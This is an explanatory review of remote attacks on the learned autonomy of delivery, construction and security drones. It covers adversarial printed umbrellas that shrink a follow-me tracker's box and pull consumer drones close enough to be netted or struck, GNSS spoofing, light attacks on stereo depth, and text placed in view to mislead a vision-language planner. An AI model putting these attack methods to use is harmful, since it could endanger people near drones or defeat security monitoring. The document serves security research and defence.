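# Remote attacks on the autonomy of delivery, construction and security drones

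## What these drones do and which parts of them are learned

Delivery, construction and security drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry parcels, survey and inspect building sites, and watch over property. Software flies them for most or all of the route, using cameras, motion sensors and satellite-navigation receivers to work out where the aircraft is and what is around it. Engineers wrote some of that software as explicit rules and equations, and other parts are models trained on examples.

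A remote attack on a drone's autonomy targets those models or the readings that feed them. Someone on the ground shows, shines, plays or transmits something that makes the aircraft misjudge its position, surroundings or task, without touching it. Some of these attacks already happen outside laboratories. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) cites jamming of satellite navigation near war zones and around sensitive sites whose operators want drones kept away. The evidence for most other kinds of attack comes from researchers' demonstrations.

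### Three kinds of work

Parcel delivery has the best figures. Walmart (2026) celebrated its millionth drone delivery on 29 May, from 66 stores in four states, and 40% of that million came in a single quarter. Infobae's *Zipline recauda USD 1.500 millones y acelera su alianza de entregas* (2026) reported that the retailer had passed two million by early November, which suggests the second million took about five months. Two companies fly Walmart's drones. Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a contract for more than 270 Walmart locations through 2027. Zipline, which started by carrying blood in Rwanda in 2016, runs 21 sites with Walmart and has agreed to add 300. Compton's *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (2026) reported that more than 3 million customers were within reach of the Walmart and Wing service in October.

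The FAA (2025), the US aviation regulator, has reviewed a plan with much higher limits for Dallas-Fort Worth: up to 75 Zipline sites with up to 400 deliveries a day around each, or up to 30,000 a day in total. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* describes a Wing plan with the same limits on sites and deliveries, and up to 24 aircraft per site. These figures are maximums for environmental review, not forecasts. Still, Zipline made over a million deliveries around Dallas alone in 2026, according to Logistics Update Africa's *Drone delivery firm Zipline hits $21.5bn valuation*.

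How close the aircraft comes to people depends on the design. Wing's drone typically cruises at 150 feet (46 metres), then descends to hover at about 25 feet (under 8 metres) and lowers the package on a line, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Zipline keeps its main aircraft at roughly 260 to 300 feet and sends down a pod, a tethered box with its own small thrusters. The pod comes down to where someone may be standing and has to hit a target about the size of a lounge chair. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards* describes one such drop at the company's test site.

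Nobody steers Zipline's or Wing's drones by hand. Zipline (2026) describes all its flights as fully autonomous, and it manages all its US flights from two remote operations centres. Wing has similar centres, where each pilot oversees many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) let one Wing pilot operate up to 50 drones, but only in places closed to the public, so that figure doesn't show how many drones each pilot oversees during home deliveries.

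The waiver requires the pilot's screen to display each drone's position, altitude, speed and navigation-signal condition, and to raise an alert when a drone leaves its permitted area or loses its link. Most of this information comes from the drone, so if someone corrupts the drone's estimate of its own position but keeps it plausible, the pilot's screen shows the same error. A pending US rule, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), with no pilot watching the aircraft directly. The rule was still a proposal in August, when *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) discussed it.

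Drones on building sites mostly survey and inspect. A survey drone flies parallel lines over the site and takes overlapping photographs, which software turns into a three-dimensional model that managers can compare with the plans. Inspection drones fly closer, often within a few metres of a facade or a crane. Newer drones do physical work at height, cleaning walls or pressing a probe against steel. The people nearby are workers, some on scaffolding at the drone's level. By default, US rules require a separate pilot for each small drone, and an operator needs a waiver like Wing's to have one pilot fly several at once. Many contractors and surveyors fly these missions but few publish counts, so a 2026 figure comparable to Walmart's is hard to find.

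A security drone typically waits in a weatherproof dock on a roof or beside a fence. An alarm, a schedule or an emergency call launches it, and an operator in a control room watches the video, so it is supervised more closely than a delivery drone. Police forces call the emergency version "drone as first responder"; Chula Vista, California, started such a programme in 2018. The practice has spread, and Wing reports working with such police programmes across all of its operating areas. Its delivery drones give way to police flights it knows about. Some security drones can also follow a person, but they must stay close enough for the person to fill a useful part of the picture, usually tens of metres or less.

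### One delivery, from sensor to doorstep

The autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns sensor readings into flight commands. Survey and patrol flights use much the same stack as parcel flights.

Some of the planning happens before takeoff. The inputs are the pickup and delivery locations, the weather, known obstacles and airspace restrictions, and the output is a route; as Wing (2021) explains, the drone also runs automated checks and does not proceed if one turns up something unexpected. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, describe this stage as path-finding, for instance a search for the shortest route in which some stretches cost more than others. That is conventional software. Zipline adds something on top: it prepares three-dimensional maps and labels of delivery sites from aerial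 surveys, according to Zipline's *Autonomy Droid Perception SWE*, a job advert. (Job adverts turn out to be among the better public sources on what these companies train.)

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists the common drone sensors as gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers, GPS receivers and barometers, with cameras and laser scanners on many drones. The gyroscopes and accelerometers together form the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures rotation and acceleration. The sensors supply raw data during flight using physics and electronics, usually with no learned parts. They respond to any source that produces the right physical effect.

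State estimation combines those numbers into one estimate of the drone's position, speed and attitude, meaning how it tilts and which way it points. The usual method is a conventional filter that repeats two moves many times a second. It predicts the new state from the previous one and the IMU readings, and then corrects the prediction with an outside measurement such as a satellite fix. For a single quantity, say distance east of the depot, the correction looks like this:

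new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

The gain lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how reliable the measurement is relative to the prediction. A large difference in brackets suggests that some input is wrong, but an attacker who deceives the drone slowly enough keeps that difference small.

The outside measurement mostly comes from GNSS, the global navigation satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo. Sharifi and colleagues report that most small drones use only GPS to follow waypoints and return home, and that an IMU on its own drifts too far within seconds or minutes. Delivery aircraft have more backups. Zipline's *Engineering for safe drone delivery* mentions backup computers, backups for the sensors that determine position and speed, and two communications systems with software to reconcile them, but it does not disclose the estimator. Such backups help when a part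 breaks, but much less when the same false signal reaches both copies.

Perception is the most heavily trained part of the stack. It turns camera images and distance readings into a map of surfaces and labels. At the delivery point, Wing's onboard computer uses "learned computer vision models" to label the ground below as road, tree or some other object, according to Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?*, while light-based sensors measure the distance to the ground and to obstacles. Zipline's models turn images from two or more cameras into the geometry and labels of the scene, according to a second advert, Zipline's *Autonomy Droid Perception SWE* (2026). The pod carries two infrared cameras for depth and a colour camera. A Zipline engineer told Scientific American that the pod can distinguish flat concrete from a flat swimming pool, presumably using its trained models, since the two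 surfaces have the same geometry.

Drone companies still use older methods alongside learned ones. In *Perception CV/ML SWE*, a job listing, Zipline asks for engineers who can combine deep learning with geometric vision and classical tracking to spot other aircraft and tall obstacles. Amazon's *a drone program taking flight* describes a design unveiled in 2019 that runs stereo vision in parallel with models trained to detect people and animals from above. Stereo vision computes distance from the small shift between two cameras' views. An attacker would have to mislead both the stereo vision and the trained models, or find a case that only one of them covers.

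The onboard planner uses the map of the ground to decide whether to keep descending, move the drop point or abandon the drop. If a car is in the spot, Wing's drone moves over slightly. Such planners are usually conventional software that applies rules and optimisation to a map, though Wing and Zipline publish no details of theirs. Some research drones choose actions with a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Neither company describes using such models in its delivery aircraft.

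Control is the last step. The controller compares the drone's estimated state with the planned path and sends motor commands to reduce the difference. It nearly always uses well-understood, conventional feedback methods rather than learned ones.

Delivery drones mostly avoid landing at the customer's house. Wing's drone winches the parcel down and flies back to its pad, and Zipline's aircraft docks by rising into a charging station from below. Unplanned landings are more of a concern. When Wing's drone cannot finish a mission, it either returns or makes a slow, controlled landing, aiming for places with fewer people, such as trees or fields. To choose that place, it needs a stored map, live labels of what its cameras see, or both, and Wing does not disclose which it uses. If it uses live labels, the emergency landing may depend on the same learned component whose failure caused the emergency.

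### Why a small change can mislead a trained model

A learned component is any part of the stack whose behaviour comes from training on data. Training adjusts the model's many weights until it gives right answers on the training images. This process doesn't force the model to rely on the features a person would use, and it does little to constrain the model's behaviour on images unlike the ones it trained on.

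A toy example shows how someone can exploit this. A model takes a grey image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "clear ground" and anything else means "obstacle". A person wouldn't notice if every pixel's brightness changed by 0.01. If those changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.01. But if someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, by the same 0.01, all the changes push the total in the same direction and it moves by 1, a hundred times as much.

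Real networks have many layers, but they often respond to small changes roughly as a single sum would, and they have far more inputs. Researchers call the doctored input an adversarial example. A model can therefore cope with rain, glare and sensor noise, which are closer to the random case, and still fail on a change that someone computed, so ordinary robustness is weak evidence that it will withstand an attack.

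An attacker normally has to place something in the physical world to fool a drone's camera, because they cannot edit the pixels directly. The camera then views it from changing distances and angles, in changing light. An adversarial pattern is an image or printed surface computed to make a model give a wrong output. Because of these viewing conditions, the patterns used against drones tend to be plainly visible and confined to one object. Shrestha and colleagues write that such an attack may make an aircraft try to avoid obstacles that do not exist.

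### How the loop corrects or enlarges an error

In flight, the stack's output moves the drone and so changes its next input, which doesn't happen when a model labels a photograph. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and it can work for or against the attacker.

A drone drifting at one metre a second, with a camera running at 30 frames a second, moves about three centimetres between frames, so it captures each frame from a slightly different position. If a false reading in one frame depended on a particular angle or glint of light, it may disappear within a few frames, before the drone has moved far, and the planner carries on. Many laboratory errors would probably disappear in the same way.

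Even a very precise controller cannot correct an error in the drone's estimated position, because it steers by that estimate. Suppose false satellite signals shift the estimate ten metres east while the drone hovers in the correct spot. The controller flies the drone ten metres west to remove the apparent error. The estimate then matches the plan, but the drone is ten metres west of where it should be.

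Something similar can happen to a drone that follows people. Its object tracker, a model that follows one chosen person or thing from frame to frame and draws a box around it, can mistakenly switch to a parked van. The drone then turns to centre the van, and the person leaves the picture. The tracker can't recover because the person doesn't appear in later images. A model's error rate on still images is therefore a poor guide to how far a drone will stray, and can suggest either too much or too little.

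### What an attacker must control and know

An attacker sets off a remotely triggered attack without touching the drone, through the light, sound or signals that reach it. The preparation may happen much earlier. For example, an attacker can plant a behaviour in a model during training and later show the camera the trigger. Breaking into the command link, which Sharifi and colleagues cover at length, is also remote, but it is a different problem because the models and readings stay sound while the drone follows the wrong person's commands.

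The routes differ in what the attacker has to control, and also in how much they have to know.

| What the attacker controls | Where it enters the stack | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| A surface in view | Learned perception, such as an object tracker | The model, or one similar enough for the pattern to carry over |
| Light | Cameras and depth estimation (working out how far away surfaces are) | How the cameras form and compare images; less about the model |
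| Sound | The IMU, then state estimation | How that sensor's hardware responds; nothing about any model |
| Radio | GNSS and traffic receivers, then state estimation or avoidance | Public signal formats, plus the drone's rough position for a subtle attack |
| Text in view | A vision-language planner | That the drone has one, and roughly what its task is |
| Training data | Any learned component | A way into the data or the model before the drone flies |

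Security researchers divide these attacks into two cases by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, and can directly compute the most damaging change to its input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe what the model or the drone does, so they try many variants or develop the attack on a similar model, which sometimes carries over to the target.

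For a parcel drone, the black-box case seems more realistic because the companies keep their models private and outsiders cannot buy the aircraft to test. Zipline also expects its perception engineers to ship a new feature, sometimes a new model, about every six weeks, so a pattern that works now may fail after an update. Relying heavily on this protection would be unwise because it is accidental, and it is weaker still for the off-the-shelf drones common on building sites, which anyone can buy and test. Keeping the model secret also does nothing against attacks that use sound or false satellite signals, because these exploit weaknesses in a sensor or a public signal.

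### What counts as evidence

Papers on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials that meet a stated condition. In one study the condition is that a box on a screen moved off its target, and in another it is that an aircraft hit something. An attack could meet the first condition in 90% of trials and the second in almost none.

The setting matters as much. A simulator can close the loop between a drone's actions and what it senses, and repeat a flight thousands of times, but the program that generates its images and sensor readings can easily leave out details such as lens flare, faded ink and propeller vibration. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *α³-SecBench*, worked even further from real flight. They took scripted drone missions, inserted false observations across seven layers from sensors to language-model reasoning, and scored 23 language models on their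 responses. Overall scores ran from 12.9% to 57.1%, and many models that noticed something wrong still failed to respond safely. These results are decent evidence about how language models reason under attack, but very little evidence about aircraft, since none flew.

Tests on recorded video use pictures from a real camera in real light, but the recording doesn't change in response to the model's output. These tests can therefore show that a model errs, but not where the drone would have gone. In bench tests, researchers expose real hardware to a physical signal. Sharifi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sound altered the output of the tiny accelerometers that drones use. Such a result shows that the sensor is vulnerable, but not whether the effect would reach a moving aircraft at a useful distance or whether the filter and backup sensors would correct for it.

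Free-flight tests answer most of those questions at once, so they deserve the most weight. They are also slow and expensive. Researchers tend to fly one or two models a modest number of times, in good weather, often using a research drone that lacks the redundancy of a commercial one. A successful free-flight attack shows that the attack can work on that aircraft under those conditions, but a Wing or Zipline drone with more sensors may or may not be vulnerable to it.

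Defences also need to be graded by whether they were tested in simulation or in real flight. A detector that catches every attack in a simulator may work less well on a real drone. Sharifi and colleagues warn that vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference in real flight can hide the signs of a false motion reading or set off false alarms.

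## Printed patterns that mislead drones following a person

Free-flight tests of printed patterns are rare, and the most informative ones involve drones that follow people. Among working drones, these tests are relevant to security and police models, since parcel drones have no reason to follow anyone and survey drones fly fixed lines. All the flights described here used small consumer drones. Whether the results apply to larger security and police models depends on how similarly those models keep their distance from the person they follow.

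### How a following drone keeps its distance

The user draws a box around a person on the controller's screen, and the picture inside the box becomes the template. In every later frame, the object tracker compares the template with an area around the last box and produces candidate boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a confidence score. The candidate with the highest score becomes the new box. The size of the search area depends on the size of the last box, so once the box has shrunk, the tracker searches a smaller part of the frame and is less likely to find the whole person again.

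The controller turns or shifts the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies it forward or backward to keep the box at its starting size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025; presented at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2026) describes this use of box size as the most widely adopted method of distance control in real following drones. The method suits a cheap aircraft because it needs only one camera and no knowledge of the person's height. But it doesn't measure distance, so the drone flies forward when the box shrinks, even if the person hasn't moved away.

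The pinhole camera, the standard simple model of a lens, shows how far forward. An object of real height s at distance d produces an image p pixels tall, where f is the focal length in pixels:

p = f × s / d

Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀. The box is then f × s / d₀ pixels tall, and the controller stores that as the size to keep. Now something makes the tracker draw a box only r times as tall as it should be, with r between 0 and 1. The drone advances until the shrunken box reaches the stored size:

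r × f × s / d = f × s / d₀, which gives d = r × d₀

The focal length and the person's height cancel, so only the shrinkage and the starting distance matter.

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the correct box around a person 1.8 metres tall and 12 metres away is 150 pixels tall. If the tracker suddenly draws a 75-pixel box instead, the controller reacts as if the person had moved to 24 metres away and sends the drone forward. At 8 metres, the person's true image is 225 pixels tall and the half-size box is about 113, still under 150, so the drone keeps moving. At 6 metres, the true image is 300 pixels tall and the half-size box is 150, so the drone stops.

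The drone stops there only because r stayed at one half. If the box shrinks further as the camera gets closer, the stopping point moves closer too. To bring the drone from 12 metres to half a metre, r has to fall to 1/24, about 4%.

An umbrella adds another factor because it hides the person, so the tracker draws its box somewhere on the fabric. If the umbrella is λ times the person's height and the box is r times the umbrella's height, the drone settles at λ × r × d₀. With an umbrella 1.2 metres across, the 1.8-metre person and a box half the umbrella's height, the drone settles at 4 metres instead of 12.

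Xie and colleagues define the shrink rate as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, and they score their digital tests that way. In their proof, however, they multiply a length by the shrink rate, which is only correct if the rate is a ratio of lengths, so r here always means that ratio. If the box keeps its shape, r is the square root of the area ratio. A box with half the area is 71% as tall, and with λ equal to 1 it would bring a drone from 12 metres to about 8.5. Xie and colleagues therefore overstate how much closer the drone comes when they say that an area ratio of 0.5 halves the distance. This error doesn't affect their flight results, because in flight they measured the distance itself.

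### Earlier attacks on trackers

Much of the early research on adversarial patterns targeted object detectors, which label each frame separately. A tracker makes such attacks harder because it carries information from frame to frame. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker has to fool the detector in 98% of 60 consecutive frames to make a system with a tracker go wrong, a rate that no detector attack at the time came close to reaching.

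Other researchers then attacked trackers directly, at first by editing the pixels of recorded video. One attack pushed the tracker's box away from its target in no particular direction, and another made the tracker lose the object. Both changed parts of the image that nobody on the ground could alter, such as the sky.

Muller and colleagues applied the idea in the physical world with a projector. Their system, AttrackZone, finds surfaces in a scene that can take projected light, then computes a light pattern that moves the box in a chosen direction. The targets were self-driving cars and surveillance cameras. Moving a pedestrian's box off the road could cause a collision, and moving an intruder's box away from a door could keep an alarm from sounding. The box went where the attackers wanted in 80.8% to 89% of real-world trials, compared with 95.5% on standard tracking videos, typically within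 about three seconds.

Other attacks used television screens and printed sheets of paper. Xie and colleagues doubt that any of these would work against a drone outdoors. A letter-size sheet is barely visible from the air, a television is awkward to carry, and a projector needs dim light and a flat surface close by. None of the earlier attacks involved distance control, so at worst the drone would lose its target and its operator could draw a new box around the person.

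In *WIP* (short for "work in progress"), Li, Brewington and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan studied the follow-me mode as a whole. They used existing tracker attacks to make a drone follow the wrong subject, and raised the success rate from 47% to 95% by exploiting sensor measurement errors and the unsteadiness of the gimbal, the motorised mount that holds the camera level. The 47% is arguably the more useful number, because it suggests that tracker attacks lose much of their force in a realistic follow-me system. The rise to 95% suggests that an attacker can recover the loss through weaknesses outside the tracker. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) later used sound to switch a drone's target, a method that belongs with attacks on motion sensors.

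A drone that follows the wrong person still keeps its distance. FlyTrap attacks the distance.

### The umbrella in digital tests

Xie and colleagues chose an umbrella because it has a large, nearly flat surface, and one person can carry it folded and then open it when a drone appears. It needs no power and hides part of the person the drone was following. The printed pattern makes the tracker draw a small box on the fabric with high confidence, which matters because a controller may ignore low-confidence boxes.

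They computed the patterns in two ways. The plain version shrinks the box in ordinary aerial images. The other adds what they call progressive distance-pulling (here "approach modelling"), which simulates the view from an approaching drone and requires the pattern to shrink the box further at each step. The geometry above explains the difference. If the tracker locks onto one fixed part of the pattern, r stays roughly constant and the drone stops partway. With approach modelling, r falls as the camera resolves finer detail, so the drone keeps approaching.

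The digital tests were white-box and covered four trackers. Three were versions of SiamRPN, a widely used design that passes the template and the search area through the same network and looks for a match. Each version used a different image network (AlexNet, ResNet or MobileNet). The fourth was MixFormer, a newer and heavier tracker built on the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers filmed four people in several outdoor settings, using 23 videos to compute the patterns and 25 to test them, and pasted the patterns digitally onto umbrellas in the footage.

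A frame counted as a success if the box lay entirely within the umbrella, covered less than a set share of its area, and had a confidence score above a set level. The final score is the average over limits from 0.1 to 0.9 for both area and confidence. The strictest limits are very hard to meet, so 50% is a stronger result than it sounds, but it doesn't mean that half of all drones would come closer.

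For comparison they tested an umbrella bearing a photograph of the person whom the tracker was following.

| Tracker | Photograph | Pattern without approach modelling | Pattern with approach modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
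| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

On average, the computed patterns did better than the photograph only with approach modelling, and slightly worse without it. Even with approach modelling, the photograph stayed marginally ahead on the AlexNet tracker, although the authors write that their full method consistently beats the photograph. The gain on MixFormer is by far the largest and raises the average.

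The photograph's effectiveness depends heavily on the person and the place. Its average fell to 27.3% when the researchers changed the location, and to 12.6% when they changed both the location and the person. The patterns with approach modelling averaged 61.8% in a new location, 56.6% with a new person and 34.0% with both changed. (The rise from 53.6% to 61.8% in a new location is probably due to differences between the sets of videos, since each average comes from only six or seven.) An attacker could therefore prepare a pattern with approach modelling without knowing who will hold it or where.

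An attacker would still have to know which tracker the drone uses. When Xie and colleagues tried patterns computed for one tracker on the other three, the average fell to 13.1% for patterns made without approach modelling and to 4.0% for patterns made with it. The patterns made with approach modelling have the strongest effect on a known tracker, but they were almost useless on the others. The researchers attribute this to how the patterns look. One pattern made without approach modelling resembled a standing person, a shape that probably affects any tracker that follows people, and it transferred best, at 18.2% on average. Approach modelling produced structures that exploited the details of a single model.

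Xie and colleagues acknowledge the weak transfer but argue that it shouldn't be the major concern, because an attacker can buy the same drone and extract its model. Other researchers have reverse-engineered parts of DJI's software, so extraction is plausible for a consumer drone. But the team didn't extract the models from the drones they bought, and nobody has extracted a commercial drone's tracker and then shown the full method working on that drone in flight. The argument is also weaker for aircraft that outsiders cannot buy, such as parcel drones.

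### Tests with a drone carried by hand

The researchers next had their patterns printed on real umbrellas and filmed them with a phone at various distances. The patterns reliably shrank the box at up to about 20 metres, which is roughly as far as consumer drones can follow a person, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40 metres. In a simulation of badly aimed umbrellas, the effect persisted with errors of up to about 10 degrees but was considerably weaker by 30.

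They also built their own following drone, with a flight controller, an onboard computer and a depth camera, and used it for what the paper calls closed-loop tests. In these tests, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand instead of flying it, for safety and to make the distance easier to measure. The experimenter stopped when the box on the screen had returned to its original size. The person and the location had both appeared in the training videos. Each tracker had seven trials, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres.

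With approach modelling, the carried drone ended up within half a metre of the umbrella in every trial on both trackers the team tested this way (MixFormer and the ResNet version of SiamRPN). Without it, the drone never got that close on any of the four trackers. This fits the geometry, since the drone stops partway if r stays constant but keeps approaching if r keeps falling.

The success rates for longer distances are less informative. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres in every trial, but several trials must have started within that distance. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four of them met the condition before the umbrella was opened. The 6-metre condition is more informative because only the closest starting point already met it. Every pattern met that condition in every trial, except the one against the MobileNet tracker, which failed once in seven trials.

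Carrying the drone rather than flying it also removed most of what could go wrong for an attacker. A multicopter tilts to accelerate, which moves the camera or makes its gimbal work harder. It can overshoot, blur its pictures or lose the target, and a commercial model may be programmed to keep a minimum distance. An overshoot could also help the attacker by carrying the aircraft past its calculated stopping point. The 100% figure therefore describes where the tracker's output would have led a drone that followed it perfectly, which is good evidence about the trackers but only indirect evidence about flight.

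### Thirty flights with consumer drones

The stronger evidence comes from black-box tests on three commercially available drones: the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. The researchers flew each drone ten times. They started the Mini 4 Pro at 12 metres; the other two follow from about 2 metres by default.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (counted as a crash) |
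|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Already within | Already within | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Already within | Already within | 80% |

Each distance corresponds to something an attacker might do next. The authors take nine metres as the range of a hand-held net launcher, and they netted a Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration. At six metres, light projected into a drone's cameras could disrupt its depth perception. At half a metre, the person can reach the drone with the umbrella. "Crash" covers both the cases where lightweight drones flew into the umbrella at speed and a demonstration where the holder struck the HoverAir.

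A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen supports the claimed cause. The tracking box shrank to a small patch of the pattern, and the drone then descended at 2.5 metres a second while moving forward at 5 metres a second.

Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern resembles a standing person and was made without approach modelling. The same pattern had also transferred best between the research trackers. The team did not set out to test approach modelling on these drones, because it had designed that method for white-box attacks. The commercial flights therefore confirm the basic weakness, that a small box brings the drone closer, but they provide no evidence for or against approach modelling, the more sophisticated method that takes up most of the paper.

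The researchers tested a plain black umbrella as a control. None of the drones reacted to it in ten repeated tests, so neither opening an umbrella nor hiding the body explains the result. Colour is also an unlikely explanation, because another patterned umbrella with a very similar distribution of colours failed. The researchers report no flights with an ordinary picture of a person as a control. Since the successful pattern looks a little like a person, it remains unclear how much the effect depended on using a computed pattern.

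Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro never crashed because it checks the state of its tracking in a way the two lighter drones do not. The starting distances could also explain much of the difference. To come within half a metre, a drone that follows from 2 metres needs a box at a quarter of its proper height, while the Mini 4 Pro, starting at 12 metres, needs one at a twenty-fourth. The successful pattern had no approach modelling, and in the hand-carried tests patterns of that kind never brought the drone within half a metre either. The drones' other sensors may also matter. According to DroneXL, a drone news site, the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. It would therefore have nothing on board to check the camera against, whereas the Mini 4 Pro does have obstacle sensing. Flying the Mini 4 Pro from a much shorter distance would help to separate these explanations.

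Ten flights per drone is also a small sample. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the gap between 60% for the Neo and 80% for the HoverAir may well be due to chance. An observer walking alongside the flight path estimated the horizontal distance from markers on the ground. This is accurate enough to show that a drone came several metres closer, but the observer could have misjudged a result near the 9-metre line.

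Even so, the evidence for this attack is stronger than for most attacks on drones. The researchers tested unmodified commercial drones in free flight without knowing their software, and the harmless umbrella had no effect.

### What it would mean for a security drone

A security drone would usually follow from further away than these, which helps protect it. If it follows from 40 metres and the pattern halves the height of the box, it settles at 20 metres, out of reach of a net or an umbrella. A minimum flying height would also limit how close it comes. Some police drones carry powerful zoom lenses, and Xie and colleagues mention one that can read a number plate from about 250 metres. A zoom lens might show the pattern in enough detail for the attack to work at long range, but the drone would then have to travel much further to come within reach. They tested no aircraft of this kind.

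Supervision should help too. An operator watching the video would see the tracking box shrink onto an umbrella and could take over if they noticed within a few seconds. At the combined speed in the screen recording, about 5.6 metres a second, the Mini 4 Pro would cover 6 metres in just over one second. The operator may not find the umbrella itself suspicious, since only ten of 200 people in an online survey picked it as the most suspicious of nine designs. But the participants weren't guards following a suspect, and a guard would presumably be more wary of someone who opens an umbrella at the drone on a dry day.

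An intruder could benefit from where the camera points as well as from the drone moving closer. While the tracking box sits on a patch of fabric, the camera stays centred on that patch, so anyone else on the site may drop out of the picture, particularly if the camera is zoomed in.

In *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, Bell quotes the lead author, Shaoyuan Xie, as saying that if seizing control is this easy, operators should reconsider using autonomous drones in public or for police work. Thirty flights with small consumer drones don't support a conclusion that broad, but they give a police force or security firm good reason to ask its supplier how the drone measures distance when it follows someone, and whether anything other than the size of the box can stop it coming closer.

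### The person under the umbrella may be the victim

Xie and colleagues use the word "attacker" with some reluctance. People have used following drones to stalk others, and someone being harassed by a drone might use the same umbrella to bring it down, identify its pilot and recover its flight logs as evidence. Alfred Chen, who leads the group, called the discovery a "double-edged sword" in an interview for *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026). He said the umbrella could help a suspect escape a police drone, but could also let ordinary people protect themselves.

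The moral case for using a pattern against a stalker's drone is reasonable, but the practical case is weaker. The pattern works only while the tracking software is flying the drone. If the stalker steers by hand, a shrunken box won't mislead them because the box no longer controls the distance. The victim would also need to own a pattern that works on that model of drone and have it within reach when the drone appears. If the pattern works, it brings the camera and propellers closer to the victim. On the Mini 4 Pro, it failed to bring the drone within 9 metres in four out of ten flights.

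Publishing these attacks probably helps people who plan ahead more than people who don't, and a burglar is more likely to plan ahead than someone surprised by a drone in their garden. But manufacturers have little reason to fix a weakness that nobody has described publicly.

### What the manufacturers have done

The team reported the problem to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026) that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses the article described, "as our products are not intended for military purposes". This doesn't address the weakness, which affects a drone filming a cyclist as much as one following a suspect. DroneXL also asked DJI for comment when the research came out, and its article still included no reply by November 2026. DJI's statement is the only response from either company that is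 easy to find, and it mentions no fix.

A quick fix is also unlikely, because the drones' software worked as designed and has no faulty line of code to correct. The tracker could be retrained on hostile patterns, but Xie and colleagues knew of no method for doing this with single-object trackers, and none that offers a mathematical guarantee. They found one defence designed for these trackers, which cleans each frame before the tracker uses it, but it needs so much computation that a drone running it would be more likely to lose its target. Their patterns also evaded several existing anomaly detectors in tests on recorded and simulated data.

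A second measurement of distance looks more promising. DroneXL suggests that a drone should check its camera against another sensor, such as a depth sensor, before acting. In the worked example above, the shrunken box implies a person 24 metres away while a rangefinder would still read 12, and the controller could stop the drone from advancing until the two distances matched. Even a crude rangefinder would catch an error of that size, unless the same umbrella could mislead it too. But it would add weight and cost to the models that crashed, which are light enough to follow someone from 2 metres.

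## Light that creates false obstacles

A second measurement of distance protects a drone only if the attacker cannot falsify it too. On small drones, this measurement usually comes from a pair of cameras, because laser scanners and radar add too much weight and cost. *Rolling in the Deep* (Guo and Tan, 2025) lists high-end models from DJI, Autel, Skydio and Parrot that rely on such stereo cameras. Bright or flickering light can make these cameras detect an obstacle where there is none, and may also make them miss a real one.

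### How two cameras measure distance

The shift of an object between the left and right images, counted in pixels, is the disparity d. With f again the focal length in pixels and B the spacing between the cameras, the distance Z is:

Z = f × B / d

For two cameras 12 centimetres apart, each with a focal length of 500 pixels, f × B is 60. A tree 20 metres away has a disparity of 3 pixels. If the software matches the tree in the left image with something 7 pixels off in the right one, the disparity becomes 10, and the tree seems to be 6 metres away. The same mistake matters far less at short range. An object 2 metres away has a true disparity of 30 pixels, so an extra 7 changes its estimated distance by less than 40 centimetres.

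The formula is plain arithmetic, as is the step before it, rectification, which uses calibration data to warp the images until each object lies on the same row in both. The vulnerable step is matching, where the software pairs the pixels that show the same point in the two images. Classical matchers compare small blocks of pixels and choose the closest fit, and many devices still use them because they need little computing power. Learned matchers are neural networks trained on image pairs with known distances. They can fill in plain surfaces where conventional depth cameras often leave gaps, and *Omni-IGN* (2026) describes a research drone that uses one to avoid obstacles indoors. Both kinds look for similar features and cannot detect that two bright spots come from different lamps.

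### Two lights and a DJI drone

*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that aims two bright lights at a drone's paired cameras. One light looks brighter to the left camera and the other to the right. The matching algorithm pairs the most prominent spot in each image, so it treats the two lights as one object. This produces a false disparity between the images, from which the drone calculates an obstacle where there is none.

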